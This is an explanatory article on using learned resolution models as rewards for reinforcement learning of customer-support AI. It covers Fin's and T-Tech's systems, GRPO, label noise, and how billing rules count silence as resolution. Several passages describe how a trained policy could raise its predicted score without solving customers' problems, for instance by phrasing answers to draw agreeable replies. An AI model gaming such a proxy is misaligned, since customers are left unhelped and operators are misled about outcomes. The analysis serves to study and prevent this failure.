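# Learned resolution models as reward signals for training customer-support AI, and how they fail

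## How a support AI answers, and what reinforcement learning needs

A customer-support AI is a language model that answers customers' questions in place of a human agent, using search tools and following company rules. Its owner wants answers that solve customers' problems. Reinforcement learning could train for this directly by letting the model try answers, scoring each one by whether it helped, and making high-scoring answers more likely. But companies seldom find out whether an answer helped, and when they do, it is often days later. One remedy is to train a second model, a *resolution model*, to estimate the probability that an answer resolves the customer's issue, and then train the first model to raise that estimate. Most of the ways this method can fail arise because the estimate can rise without the customer's problem being solved.

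### From question to reply

Suppose a customer asks where their bonus for referring a friend is. In Fin, a commercial support agent from the software company Intercom, a small model first summarizes the issue. A retrieval model then searches help articles and other sources for passages close in meaning to that summary, and a reranker scores the passages and keeps the most useful. An answer model (Apex 2.0 in the current version) either writes a reply from those passages or hands the question to a person. Fin's *AI engineered for precision, speed, and reliability*, which covers the pipeline with the previous answer model, also describes a check of the draft for accuracy and safety before it reaches the customer.

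*Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues, 2026) describes a looser arrangement at the company T-Tech, whose agent handles referral questions much like this one. A single model works in a loop. It calls one of seven read-only tools, for example to look up the customer's application or search the company's documents, then uses the result to decide whether to call another tool or stop. The documents consist of only 12 files, with 47,000 tokens in all (a token is a word or a piece of one). The loop can end in an answer, a clarifying question or a *handoff*, which passes the conversation to a human agent. The model drafts each answer and checks it against what it retrieved before sending it.

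The customer may then write back that the bonus has arrived, ask something else, demand a person, or close the window without replying. Fin runs a small classifier on any reply to label it as positive feedback, negative feedback or neither, and to detect whether the conversation has ended. Whether the company then logs the issue as resolved depends on its own rules, and customers who leave without replying are hard to classify under any such rule.

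### Copying answers and trying them

The simpler way to train the answer model is *supervised fine-tuning*. Engineers collect conversations with good answers and adjust the model's weights to make each successive token of those answers more probable. The model learns to imitate these answers, so training doesn't require anyone to score them.

Human agents' replies are worse training examples for a support AI than one would expect. A human agent can see records that the model cannot. When Stoianov and colleagues checked 8,680 factual claims from old T-Tech replies against the documents and records open to their model, they could verify 74.8% of them, and only 54.8% of the replies had no unresolved claims. A model that copies the unverified claims learns to state things it has no means of knowing. Even when the replies were rewritten to keep only the supported claims, a model trained on them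 met the customer's need in 55.2% of cases, compared with 80.4% for one trained on filtered transcripts from a stronger model, GPT-5.5.

Reinforcement learning trains a model without example answers to copy. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, a guide for developers, describes a repeated cycle in which the model produces several answers to a query, a grader gives each one a number, called the *reward*, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights to make answers with high rewards more likely. The thing being trained is the *policy*, a rule for choosing outputs. For a language model, the policy is the model itself, treated as a probability distribution over possible answers to a query. Sometimes a program can compute the reward, as when it checks a sum. Where it can't, a trained *reward model* reads the query and the answer and outputs the reward. A resolution model is one type of reward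 model.

Kyle Corbitt, who founded the reinforcement-learning company OpenPipe, gives one reason why reinforcement learning is worth the extra work in The Cognitive Revolution's *The RL Fine-Tuning Playbook*. Training a model to copy example answers overwrites every token, even where the model's own wording was already fine, and each needless change risks damaging some other ability. Reinforcement learning works on answers the model wrote itself, so more of its changes fall on the tokens that separate a good answer from a bad one. Corbitt therefore expects it to have a higher limit on performance.

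T-Tech's results mostly support his claim. On 500 held-out conversations, a judge model flagged 13.6% of the supervised model's text answers for unsupported or false statements or broken response rules, compared with 8.6% of the reinforcement-trained model's. The reinforcement-trained model had the lower rate even though it gave a text answer far more often (88.9% of cases against 60.2%), but it did worse at meeting the customer's need (71.5% against 80.4%). With live customers, human assessors found critical errors in 0.9% of the reinforcement-trained model's conversations they reviewed, against 3.1% for the supervised model. T-Tech based the reward on checking the claims in each answer, not on customers' reactions, so it measured accuracy and coverage, and only indirectly whether customers got what they needed.

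Reinforcement learning also requires a policy that already succeeds sometimes, because the algorithm can only reinforce what it has sampled. According to OpenAI's guide, a model with a success rate of zero on a task will not improve.

### The objective, and how GRPO pursues it

Written as mathematics, the aim is to find the policy $\pi$ that maximises expected reward minus a penalty for drifting too far from where training began. The RLHF Book, an open textbook on training language models from human feedback, gives this as the standard form:

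$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

Here $x$ is a query, $y$ an answer drawn from the policy, $r(x,y)$ the reward, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the starting model, which stays frozen. The last term is the *KL divergence*, a measure of how far the policy's outputs have moved from the starting model's:

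$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

The KL divergence between the policy and the starting model is zero when both assign the same probabilities, and it grows as the policy comes to favour answers that the starting model would rarely have given. The constant $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalises this divergence. If the policy has become ten times as likely as the starting model to give a certain answer, the log ratio is about 2.3. With $\beta = 0.1$, an answer with that ratio and a reward of 0.8 contributes only about 0.57 to the objective. A smaller $\beta$ lets the policy move further from the starting model to gain reward.

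The penalty exists because the starting model already answers a wide range of queries fluently and sensibly, while the reward is only a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for what the designers want. But the penalty is imprecise. Corbitt points out that it constrains the probabilities of outputs rather than the weights, and that it penalizes a pointless change of phrasing as heavily as a correction the model badly needed.

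The objective leaves open how to turn rewards into changes of weight. One popular method is *group relative policy optimisation*, or GRPO, which the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek introduced and which T-Tech used. An older method, PPO, trains an additional model to predict how much reward to expect, so that the algorithm can tell whether an answer did better or worse than expected. GRPO does without the additional model. It samples a group of $G$ answers to the same query and compares them with each other. Answer $i$ gets the *advantage*

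$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

that is, its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. Every token in the answer carries the same advantage. A positive one makes those tokens more likely and a negative one makes them less likely, within limits on how far a single update can go.

Take four answers to the question about the bonus, with rewards 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.3. The mean is 0.6 and the standard deviation about 0.21, so the advantages are +1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. Now suppose the rewards had been 0.61, 0.60, 0.60 and 0.59. The advantages come out exactly the same! Dividing by the standard deviation blows a gap of one hundredth up to the size of a gap of three tenths. The RLHF Book describes this bias towards queries whose answers score nearly alike, along with a variant of GRPO that leaves the division out. For a reward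 that comes from a trained model the bias deserves some attention, since a difference of 0.01 between two predictions may well be noise, and GRPO in its original form would train on it at full strength. (What practitioners now call GRPO has changed a good deal. Corbitt reckons it is further from DeepSeek's original than the original was from its predecessors.)

So the method needs many rewards, one for each of several answers to the same query, over thousands of queries. T-Tech trained on 4,270 past conversations. At eight answers per conversation, a single pass would require 34,160 rewards.

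### Why customers' reactions make a poor reward

Customers could supply those rewards, since they know whether they got their bonus, but they rarely say. Potteiger (2026), in *What sentiment analysis can't see*, examined 70,450 support conversations that an online fundraising platform handled through Intercom and Fin between November 2025 and April 2026. Customers rated 5.55% of them. Most ratings were the top score, and only 355 were a 3 or lower, which is roughly one explicit complaint per 200 conversations. Other support operations report similar coverage. Hong and Potteiger (2026), in *Dimensionality in Satisfaction Ratings*, counted 537 ratings on 8,880 contacts at a consumer-goods firm, about 6%. Fin's *Why an AI-driven Customer Experience Score will replace human-surveyed CSAT* reports 8% across Intercom's customers, because companies send the survey after 39% of conversations and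 21% of recipients fill it in.

Users give feedback even less often through buttons beside individual messages. At Meta, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, found a "Love" reaction on about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages. Hong, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *UXBench*, found 65 explicit dislikes in 40,000 sessions with a Chinese assistant. Their explanation is that clicking the button does almost nothing to get the user's task done.

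The few customers who respond may not be representative of the rest. In Hong and Potteiger's data, average satisfaction across all transcripts, as estimated by a language model, was 2.91 out of 5, compared with 3.62 for the contacts with a rating. That gap depends on the model's estimates for customers who gave no rating, and the contacts include phone calls with human agents. Intercom found the same skew in conversations handled by humans but no sign of it in those handled by its AI. How much non-response skews satisfaction ratings for a support AI is therefore an open question, but I would not assume it has no effect.

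Outcomes that do not depend on a click take time to show. T-Tech tracks *repeat contact*, when the same customer comes back within 48 hours, because a closed conversation may have solved nothing. This is a sensible way to check a finished system, but it is too slow for training. Han and colleagues trained their chatbot in about 10,000 steps over one or two days. If each step had to wait 48 hours for its rewards, the run would take about 55 years. A company could take fewer and larger steps, or learn from old logs, and some do. Even so, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) found that reinforcement learning reaches production more often where repeated decisions bring frequent feedback, which customer support lacks even though its decisions are repeated.

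GRPO has a further problem, because each customer sees only one answer. *Personalizing Large Language Model Agents with Small Policy Models* (2026) has the same restriction in its formal set-up, where feedback exists only for the action the system took. In a group of one, the reward equals the group's mean, so the advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing. Pooling different customers who asked similar questions would fill the group, but differences in reward would then reflect the customers' accounts, problems and patience as well as the quality of the answers.

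For T-Tech, learning from live reactions would also have meant sending bad answers to people asking about their money. The judge flagged 68.6% of the text answers from the open model T-Tech started with, before any training. That share was 76.7% for a model trained with an experimental reward that gave credit for covering the human agent's points but did not penalize invention. T-Tech instead trained on past conversations with saved copies of the customer records, and let only screened candidates answer real customers.

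A company can train a model on past conversations whose outcomes it has recorded. The model can then score any number of untried answers to the same query immediately, without waiting for real outcomes or testing the answers on customers. Han and colleagues, for example, trained a model to predict their rare Love reactions and used its prediction as a reward.

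## What counts as a resolved issue

Before a company can train a model on past support conversations, it must decide which ones ended well. Its logs contain labels assigned under the company's rules, and these can differ from what happened to the customer. A model trained on those labels adds its own errors.

### Predicted, recorded and solved

Every conversation has three values that are easy to confuse. The *predicted resolution*, $\hat p$, is the resolution model's output, a number between 0 and 1. The *recorded resolution*, $R$, is 1 if the company logs the conversation as resolved under its rules and 0 if it doesn't. The *solved issue*, $S$, is 1 if the customer's problem is gone, regardless of what was logged, and 0 otherwise. A company can compute $\hat p$ as soon as the AI answers and look up $R$ some hours or days later, but it seldom observes $S$.

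Call the difference between predicted and recorded resolution the *prediction gap*, and the difference between recorded resolution and solved issues the *recording gap*. On average, over many conversations, they add up to the whole distance between the score and the truth:

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat p]-\Pr(S=1)=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}[\hat p]-\Pr(R=1)}_{\text{prediction gap}}+\underbrace{\Pr(R=1)-\Pr(S=1)}_{\text{recording gap}}$$

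Suppose a resolution model gives a batch of conversations an average score of 0.80, the company records 70% of them as resolved under its rules, and 55% of the customers no longer have their problem. The prediction gap is 10 points and the recording gap is 15. Engineers can try to reduce the prediction gap with more data or a better model, because they have $R$ to check against. Those changes won't reduce the recording gap, because even a model that predicted $R$ perfectly would reproduce every mistake in $R$.

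Averages can also hide the recording gap, because its two kinds of error cancel:

$$\Pr(R=1)-\Pr(S=1)=\Pr(R=1,\,S=0)-\Pr(R=0,\,S=1)$$

If a company counts 15 of 100 conversations as resolved when they weren't, and fails to count another 15 that were, its resolution rate is exactly right but 30 of its labels are wrong. The rate might be good enough for a quarterly report, but the labels are a poor basis for training because the model learns from each one.

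### The rules in use

Fin, the customer-support agent from the company formerly called Intercom, sets out its current rule for counting resolutions in its help article on pricing. Fin must first have given an actual answer, so a reply to a greeting doesn't qualify. If the customer then writes something like "Ok thanks", Fin logs a *confirmed resolution*. If the customer leaves without asking for more help, Fin logs an *assumed resolution* 24 hours after its last answer. Fin logs neither if the customer asks a follow-up question, asks for a person, or goes silent after a clarifying question from Fin, because a clarifying question isn't an answer. If the customer later returns to the same conversation for more help, Fin removes the resolution from the count, even in a later billing period.

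Ribeiro (2025) explains in *Was that helpful?* that the company typically values confirmed resolutions more than the other kind, because they come with a clear signal from the user. But even a confirmed resolution depends on a classifier reading the reply correctly, and a "yes please" to the offer of a human agent can look like thanks. Dina (2026) reports in *Salesforce closes Fin and weighs a $2bn Listen Labs deal* that the company puts Fin's average at 76% of queries resolved without a human. This headline figure counts recorded resolutions of both kinds.

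Under the tiers Zendesk introduced on May 18, 2026, a conversation must go 72 hours without a follow-up before a language model reads it and judges whether the AI satisfied the request. Conversations that pass are recorded as "verified resolutions", and those that fail as "contained resolutions", which don't count against the business's paid allowance. This is stricter than counting silence alone, but the label then depends partly on a language model's judgment of the transcript. A resolution model trained on such labels would be learning to predict that judgment, and the two models could share blind spots.

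Other companies record only whether a human agent had to take part. T-Tech's main measure, which Stoianov and colleagues call automation, is the share of conversations that close without a human operator. The Brazilian digital bank Nubank tracks a similar measure called the self-service rate. In *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale*, Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues (2026) define it as the fraction of support needs that automated channels resolve without escalation to a person. They also point out that a company can usually trade it against customer satisfaction. If Nubank sends hard cases and frustrated customers straight to human agents, satisfaction rises and the self-service rate falls, even though the AI's answers haven't improved.

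A company can instead count an issue as resolved if the customer doesn't come back, but then it must choose how long to wait. In T-Tech's largest live test, 21.9% of the new agent's customers made repeat contact within 24 hours, 28.9% within 48 hours and 39.8% within five days. Someone who returns on the fourth day counts as a success under a 48-hour rule and as a failure under a five-day one. The same agent closed 80.8% of conversations without an operator. If that figure and the five-day figure are shares of the same conversations, at least 20.6% of all conversations ended without an operator but were followed by another contact within five days. Some of those customers will have had a new question, so repeat contact is an imperfect sign of failure, but 20.6% is far too large a share to ignore when treating closure as success.

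Satisfaction ratings come directly from the customer, which is their main advantage, but they are scarce and reflect more than whether the problem was solved. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) found that in one group of Alibaba chats involving an AI agent, duration fell by 64.6% and ratings fell by 0.858 points. The study attributes the lower ratings to differences in how the AI and human workers communicate, not to how well they resolved issues. If that is right, a company that used ratings to measure resolution would have marked these chats down for their communication style.

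### Five hard cases

Five customers contact a support AI. The first gets a correct answer and closes the window. The second gets a useless answer, gives up and closes the window. Neither returns or fills in a survey. The third says thanks and gives a top rating, but finds the next day that the fix has failed and opens a new chat. The fourth asks for a refund that company policy rules out, gets a correct and polite refusal, leaves without arguing and gives a low rating. The fifth has a problem that only a human agent can handle, so the AI transfers the conversation to one, who fixes it.

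| Customer | Problem gone? | Fin's rule | Closure without a person | No repeat contact in 48 hours | Satisfaction rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves happy, in silence | Yes | Assumed resolution | Resolved | Resolved | None |
| Gives up, in silence | No | Assumed resolution | Resolved | Resolved | None |
| Says thanks, then the fix fails | No | Confirmed resolution | Resolved | Not resolved | High |
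| Gets a correct refusal | Debatable | Assumed resolution | Resolved | Resolved | Low |
| Needs a person and gets one | Yes, thanks to the person | Not resolved | Not resolved | Resolved | High |

The two silent customers leave identical records, so no rule based only on what customers do after the answer can distinguish them, however long the company waits. The company would also need to know whether the answer was correct, whether the bonus later reached the account, or how the customer replied to a direct question. Zendesk's language-model check is an attempt to get this kind of information. It should catch a useless answer if the problem is visible in the text, but it won't catch one that reads well and describes a button the customer doesn't have.

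The third customer's "thanks" is the strongest signal in Fin's system, but here it is wrong. Customers usually say "thanks" because an answer looks right, before they have tried it. Fin would correct the record if the customer returned to the old conversation, but this one opened a new chat. *Does anyone track whether customers come back on a different channel* (2026), a thread on the company's user forum, raises the same concern about people who give up on chat and make contact another way. A repeat-contact rule catches this customer only if the company can recognise the same person across channels.

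The refund case is awkward for a different reason. The issue is solved if the customer's problem was not knowing where they stood, but not if it was the missing money. The definition of a solved issue doesn't settle which reading to use, so a company has to pick a convention before it labels any conversations. A correct answer is also different from a solved issue. An AI that granted every refund would solve more customers' problems, but some of those refunds would be wrong.

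Handoffs are also hard to score. Counting every handoff as a failure penalises the AI for recognising its limits, but counting every one as a success rewards it for handing off easy questions. If Fin escalates by default, because the customer asks for a person or seems frustrated, it records no resolution and charges nothing. If Fin completes a procedure that the business has written to end in a handoff, it charges the same price as for a resolution, but this "procedure handoff" doesn't change its resolution rate. Some billed conversations therefore don't count as resolved, and an engineer who used the billing data as training labels would be mixing resolutions with procedure handoffs.

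### How often silence hides a failure

The damage from the silent cases depends on how common they are. *What You Say Versus When You Say It*, a January 2026 working paper, gives an estimate from a related setting. Castellanos, Daw and Yom-Tov studied 70,662 chats from late 2021 between customers of a US food-delivery company and its human agents, who had an AI system that suggested replies. The company's software closed 27.3% of the chats automatically. They estimate that about 19% of all the chats closed before the customer had finished.

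The data had no customer identifiers, so the researchers could not count returning customers. Instead they searched for chats that opened with a complaint about an earlier one, for example that it had "timed out", and found 436. For each, they looked through the previous 60 minutes for a chat about the same issue at the same stage, and matched the pairs by hand. This gave 96 verified premature closures. Another 5,145 chats ended with a clear sign of success, such as thanks. The remaining 65,421 chats, or 93% of the total, may or may not have been resolved.

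The 436 complaints set a floor of about 0.6%. To get from there to an estimate, the authors used *positive-unlabelled learning*, a method for data in which a few cases are known positives and the rest are a mixture. Let $V=1$ if a chat closed prematurely, and let $L=1$ if it is also one of the verified cases. The method assumes that every premature closure has the same chance $\delta$ of ending up verified. The probability that a chat with features $x$ is a verified case is then

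$$g(x)=\Pr(L=1\mid x)=\delta\,\Pr(V=1\mid x)$$

A classifier trained to tell verified premature closures from unlabelled chats provided the estimate of $g$. Its average score on verified cases held out from training was about 0.007, which served as the estimate of $\delta$. Dividing each unlabelled chat's score by $\delta$ gave an average of 0.19, so unlabelled chats scored on average about a fifth as high as verified premature closures.

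The standard error is 0.056, so sampling noise alone allows a range of roughly 8% to 30%, and the assumptions add more doubt. Customers who return within an hour, complain, and mention a specific item or location are surely not a random sample of everyone the system cut off. The calculation also assumes that premature closures are recognisable from the features. Where they aren't, the classifier gives verified cases scores that are too low, which makes $\delta$ too small and the final estimate too large. In the extreme case, a classifier that gave every chat the same score would produce an estimate of 100%. The 19% estimate also seems implausibly high, because if only automatic closures can be premature, it means that about 70% of automatic closures were mistakes.

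So the 19% is a rough figure, and it can't be carried over to Fin or any other support AI, because these were conversations with people and a 24-hour window is much less likely than a short timeout to expire while a customer is still typing. Separately, some customers give up. Castellanos and colleagues cite earlier work that found "silent abandonment", leaving without any closing signal, at rates often above 20% of customers. Both numbers give a company reason to measure the error rate of its assumed resolutions before it trains on silence as though it meant success, though neither number is that error rate.

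### Paying for assumed resolutions

Vendors also use these records for billing. Fin costs $0.99 per resolution, with at most one charge per conversation. On March 12, 2026, the billing unit became the broader "outcome", which made procedure handoffs billable (Fin, 2026, *Fin's Pricing Metric is Evolving*). Intercom's argument for the model is that businesses pay only when the AI resolves a customer's problem. According to the notes to The Cognitive Revolution's *The Customer Service Revolution*, an interview with the company's leaders, Intercom lost money on the price at first, but the pricing gave the company and its customers a strong shared interest. Zendesk also prices its AI by resolution, and Salesforce began offering pay-per-resolution pricing for its own support agent in July 2026.

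The shared interest holds as long as recorded resolutions track solved issues. Assumed resolutions weaken it, because the vendor earns the same $0.99 whether a customer leaves happy or silently gives up. According to Fin's help article, Fin bills an assumed resolution when a frustrated customer simply leaves after an answer, unless it detected the frustration and escalated first.

Businesses have complained about this for some time on Intercom's forum. The longest-running complaint, *Fin's flawed assumed resolved & pricing design* (bosbeest, 2025), comes from a supplier of photo equipment for theme parks and museums. When Fin gave a stressed venue the wrong instructions, the supplier's staff would immediately step in with the right ones. Intercom then billed the chat as an assumed resolution because the venue had never asked for a person. To avoid the charge, staff would have had to wait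 while the venue worked through the wrong steps. The supplier complained that each quick reply from staff during a server outage cost a dollar. According to the supplier, Intercom designed the rule to stop businesses from avoiding the fee by stepping in after every correct answer.

That is a fair worry for a vendor, because if any staff reply cancelled the charge, a business could let Fin do the work and then avoid paying by adding "Glad that helped!" For a few days in May 2025, the company seemed ready to accept this risk. At a product event on May 21, it announced that a conversation would not count if a teammate replied after Fin, but it soon withdrew this as a mistake. In *Fin's flawed resolution assumption* (bosbeest, 2025), a staff member apologised and restated the rule that Fin bills a conversation if the customer got an answer and didn't ask for further help. An engineer in the earlier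 thread had been more sympathetic, agreeing that stepping in for a customer "should be seen as good judgment". He suggested announcing outages with a banner and switching Fin off while they last.

The published rules support the complaint's main point. Sher's *Fin AI Agent outcomes*, the help article for businesses that use Fin inside Intercom's own software, confirms that a conversation Fin has answered and not escalated still counts as a resolution when a teammate takes it over or closes it manually. Fin also marks a conversation as resolved, and charges for it, if a customer asks for a person, a setting makes Fin collect some information first, and the customer then stops replying.

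The forum posts show that some businesses dispute Fin's assumed resolutions, but we can't tell from them how many are wrong. The photo supplier reviewed 40 conversations from four weeks, of which Fin had marked 16 as resolved, and judged that Fin had not solved 9 of the 16. That would cut the resolution rate from 40% to 17.5% (the post gives 12.5%, apparently a slip). In *Assumed resolved conversations often unresolved* (2026), another business writes that "a lot" of its assumed resolutions were not resolved. These are dissatisfied customers judging their own small samples, and businesses whose assumed resolutions are fine have little reason to post.

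A later contributor to bosbeest's thread thought both sides were partly right, because Fin does deduct a resolution when the customer reopens the conversation, but the charge can stand if an agent steps in and the customer never writes again. They also complained that nobody could check the charges because invoices didn't list the individual conversations. Sher's article now explains how to find every conversation behind a charge in the software. A business can therefore read a sample of its assumed resolutions and count the failures, and it would need to do so before using them as training labels. Chats where staff stepped in to correct Fin's answer deserve particular attention, because they are logged as positive examples, and a resolution model trained on them would learn to approve the answers that staff had to correct.

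## Training a model to predict resolution

Two kinds of model used on support conversations are easy to confuse. A *feedback classifier* takes the customer's reply and outputs whether the answer helped. A *resolution model* makes its prediction before the customer replies, using only the query, the answer and the evidence behind the answer. This is harder than classifying a reply such as "yeah thx".

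Reinforcement learning needs the resolution model. If GRPO samples eight new answers to a query from last month, a feedback classifier has no input, because no customer has replied to them. Engineers could instead have a language model play the customer and run the classifier on its reply. But a simulated reply is also a prediction of how a customer would react, so it has its own errors. Feedback classifiers and resolution models do work well together, since a company can use a classifier to label its old conversations and then train a resolution model on those labels.

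Predicting without the reply is harder, because customers know things that a model can't always work out from the query and answer. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) tested this by planting errors in good answers to 500 difficult queries, such as dropping the condition from a database command so that it deleted every account, not only the inactive ones. A second model then tried to repair each answer, once with simulated user feedback about the error and once without. A judge model compared the two repairs without seeing the feedback. In the 205 cases where only the repair made with feedback fixed the error, the judge preferred that repair just 54.6% of the time. With feedback from real users, it preferred the fixed answer 34% of the time, but in that test the labels for which answer was fixed agreed poorly with human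 annotators.

These cases are harder than average because they are errors that the repairing model missed on its own. A resolution model also has an advantage over a judge because it learns from past outcomes. If an instruction always fails, the logs will show it even when the text looks fine. But no amount of training will let the model determine which version of the app a customer has if that isn't in the input.

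Researchers disagree somewhat about how useful users' replies are for training. Liu, Zhang and Choi found in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) that using the content of users' feedback improved a model on short questions but not on longer, more complex ones. Don-Yehiya and colleagues think results like this occur partly because judges fail to recognise the improvement.

### Earlier predictors of success

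Researchers have tried to predict whether a dialogue satisfied its user since at least 1997, when the PARADISE framework estimated satisfaction from task completion and features of the dialogue such as its length. But they could measure task completion only if they had assigned the task.

*Learning from Real Users* (Su, Vandyke and colleagues, 2015) replaced that check with a neural network. The system in the study gave callers information about restaurants in Cambridge. For each turn, the network received 617 numbers describing what the caller had probably said, the system's estimate of what they wanted, its reply and the length of the call so far. The training data came from simulated callers with known goals. With 18,000 training dialogues, the network predicted success correctly more than 93% of the time. Its predictions were then used to reward a policy that talked to paid users, with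 20 points for a predicted success and minus one for each turn. Users rated 89.5% of the resulting policies' dialogues as successful, compared with 84.9% for policies trained with knowledge of the assigned task.

A year later, Su, Gašić and colleagues (2016), in *On-line Active Reward Learning for Policy Optimisation in Spoken Dialogue Systems*, trained a reward model without simulated callers. The model started with no labelled dialogues and learned from users' ratings during policy training. The system prompted users for a rating only when the model's estimated uncertainty was high, and the model allowed for errors in the ratings.

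Both reward models scored finished dialogues, including everything the user had said. That was enough at the time because the policy learned from live conversations, one after another. They could not have compared eight answers that had never been sent, because there would have been no user replies to score.

Later work in customer service predicted outcomes during the conversation. Wen (2020), in *Turn-level Dialog Evaluation with Dialog-level Weak Signals*, trained a model on a sample of 1.6 million Amazon support chats to predict, after every token, whether the customer would contact Amazon again. Each chat had only one outcome, so Wen used it as the label for every token. Accuracy was 72% before the chat provided any information and 83% after 512 tokens, so the whole exchange, including the customer's own words, added only 11 points. Wen also proposed rewarding each sentence by how much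 it raised the prediction. Liang, Takanobu and colleagues (2021), in *Turn-Level User Satisfaction Estimation in E-commerce Customer Service*, also lacked turn-level labels. They treated the estimation as a reinforcement-learning problem, which let them train on ratings of whole sessions, and their model outperformed the supervised models they tried.

Snorkel AI, a company that sells tools for preparing training data, describes a telecoms client that now has two models. One predicts satisfaction with a whole conversation, using the customer's words and changes in sentiment. The other rates each of the assistant's responses quickly enough to catch a bad one in real time.

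### Fin's feedback classifier

Fin's feedback classifier, as Ribeiro describes it, is based on ModernBERT-large, a text-classification model with 395 million parameters, which is small compared with current language models. Its input is Fin's last turn and the customer's reply. Ribeiro's team left out the earlier conversation because they thought more context might distract the model. If the text is too long, the software cuts the start of Fin's turn and the end of the customer's reply, because Fin usually ends a message by asking whether it helped, and customers usually start theirs by answering.

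The classifier labels the feedback, detects the end of a conversation, and detects whether the reply contains a follow-up question or further information. A customer who writes "Yes, but apparently my email is also wrong" has given positive feedback but still needs help, which a single label would miss. The classifier learns all three tasks at once by minimising the sum of their errors.

The training set contained 900,000 interactions in English from about 5,000 of Intercom's client businesses, and the test set contained another 99,000. The labels came from the large language model that Fin was using for this task at the time. High test scores therefore show that ModernBERT imitates that model well, but not necessarily that it interprets customers correctly. To check the labels, Ribeiro had Claude 4 Sonnet label 5,000 of the test examples independently.

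The table gives F1 scores for the feedback task. F1 combines precision (of the replies given a label, the share that should have it) and recall (of the replies that should have a label, the share that were given it). A perfect score is 1.

| Feedback | ModernBERT against the old model's labels | ModernBERT against Claude's labels | Old model against Claude's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
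| Negative | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Positive | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.88 |

Performance drops most on negative feedback, the category that matters most for finding failed answers. By Claude's labels, 24% of the replies that ModernBERT classified as negative were not negative, and it missed 23% of those that were. Claude also makes mistakes, so 0.77 measures agreement between two models, and the true score could be higher or lower. But the drop from 0.92 shows how much testing a model against labels from the same source as its training data can inflate its score.

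Ribeiro gives two examples in which the old model labelled a customer's agreement as positive feedback. In one, Fin asked whether a customer with a deposit problem would like to give more details, and the customer replied "Ok". In the other, Fin explained that only a person could unlock the customer's card, offered to connect them to one, and asked whether that was what they were looking for. The customer repeated the request and added "Yes please". ModernBERT correctly labelled both replies as no feedback, even though it was trained on the old model's labels. This can happen because, when a labeller gets some replies wrong but most similar ones right, a model trained on all of them tends to learn the more common label.

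### What wrong labels teach

A resolution model can recover from label errors in the same way, provided that they are equally common for all answers. Suppose an answer solves the issue with probability $p$. Let $\alpha$ be the chance that the labels count a failure as a success, and $\beta$ the chance that they count a success as a failure. The probability of a positive label is then

$$q=(1-\beta)\,p+\alpha\,(1-p)=\alpha+(1-\alpha-\beta)\,p$$

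If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constant and add up to less than 1, a higher $p$ always gives a higher $q$. The noise shrinks the differences between answers, so the model needs more data to detect them, but it would still rank the answers correctly.

When the error rates depend on the answer, a resolution model can learn to score the worse answer higher. Suppose answer A solves 60% of issues, with $\alpha=0.05$ and $\beta=0.1$, so it gets a positive label 56% of the time. Answer B solves only 50%, but it ends by asking "Would you like more details?", and many customers whose problem remains say yes. If this raises $\alpha$ to 0.3, B gets a positive label 60% of the time. A resolution model that fits these labels perfectly will score B higher, and more data will only make this ranking more certain. Ribeiro's two examples involve this kind of question, although nobody has published how often it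 causes errors in Fin's labels.

Errors in the other direction also depend on the answer. Han and colleagues noticed that their model of Love reactions gave low scores to some correct refusals, because users seldom react warmly to a refusal. Filtering such examples out of the training data helped only slightly. A support AI that correctly refuses a refund would face the same problem if its labels came from customers' reactions.

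### Building the predictor

Each training example for a resolution model consists of the conversation up to an answer, the evidence, the answer and a label. The input must exclude anything that happened after the answer. If it includes the customer's reply or the total number of messages, the model will rely on that information and do well on old logs, but fail on newly sampled answers, which have no reply.

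The evidence given to a resolution model should include the passages and customer records available to the policy. Stoianov and colleagues found that missing or incomplete customer records explained about half of the cases in which they couldn't verify a claim in a human agent's reply. Without those records, a resolution model would have to score "your bonus arrives on Friday" by how plausible it sounds. Han and colleagues' model received only the conversation and the answer, and it distinguished poorly between factual and false answers. They concluded it was probably useful only for improving tone and style.

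Their model is otherwise a good example of how to build a predictor from this kind of data. They replaced the output layer of Llama 3 8B, an open language model, with one that produces a single probability. The input was up to ten turns of conversation, the user's latest message and the chatbot's answer. The label was 1 if the user gave that answer a Love reaction and 0 if not. Support labels are usually less precise because they apply to the whole conversation. If a customer thanks the chatbot after three answers, engineers have to decide whether to credit the last one or all three.

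The usual training objective for such a model is *cross-entropy loss*. In the notation of the previous section, with $x$ for the query, $e$ for the evidence and $y$ for the answer, the loss on one example is

$$L=-\big[R\log\hat p+(1-R)\log(1-\hat p)\big],\qquad \hat p=p_\theta(R=1\mid x,e,y)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights. If the model predicts 0.9 and the company records a resolution, the loss is about 0.11. If the company records none, it is 2.3, so confident mistakes are expensive. The average loss is lowest when $\hat p$ equals the true probability of a recorded resolution, so the model's target is $R$ and not $S$, whether the customer's problem is gone.

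Prompting a large language model to predict resolution may work less well than training a model to do it. On a related task, predicting whether a support chat was complete, Castellanos and colleagues found that a small text classifier trained on their data did well, while much larger language models given only instructions did poorly.

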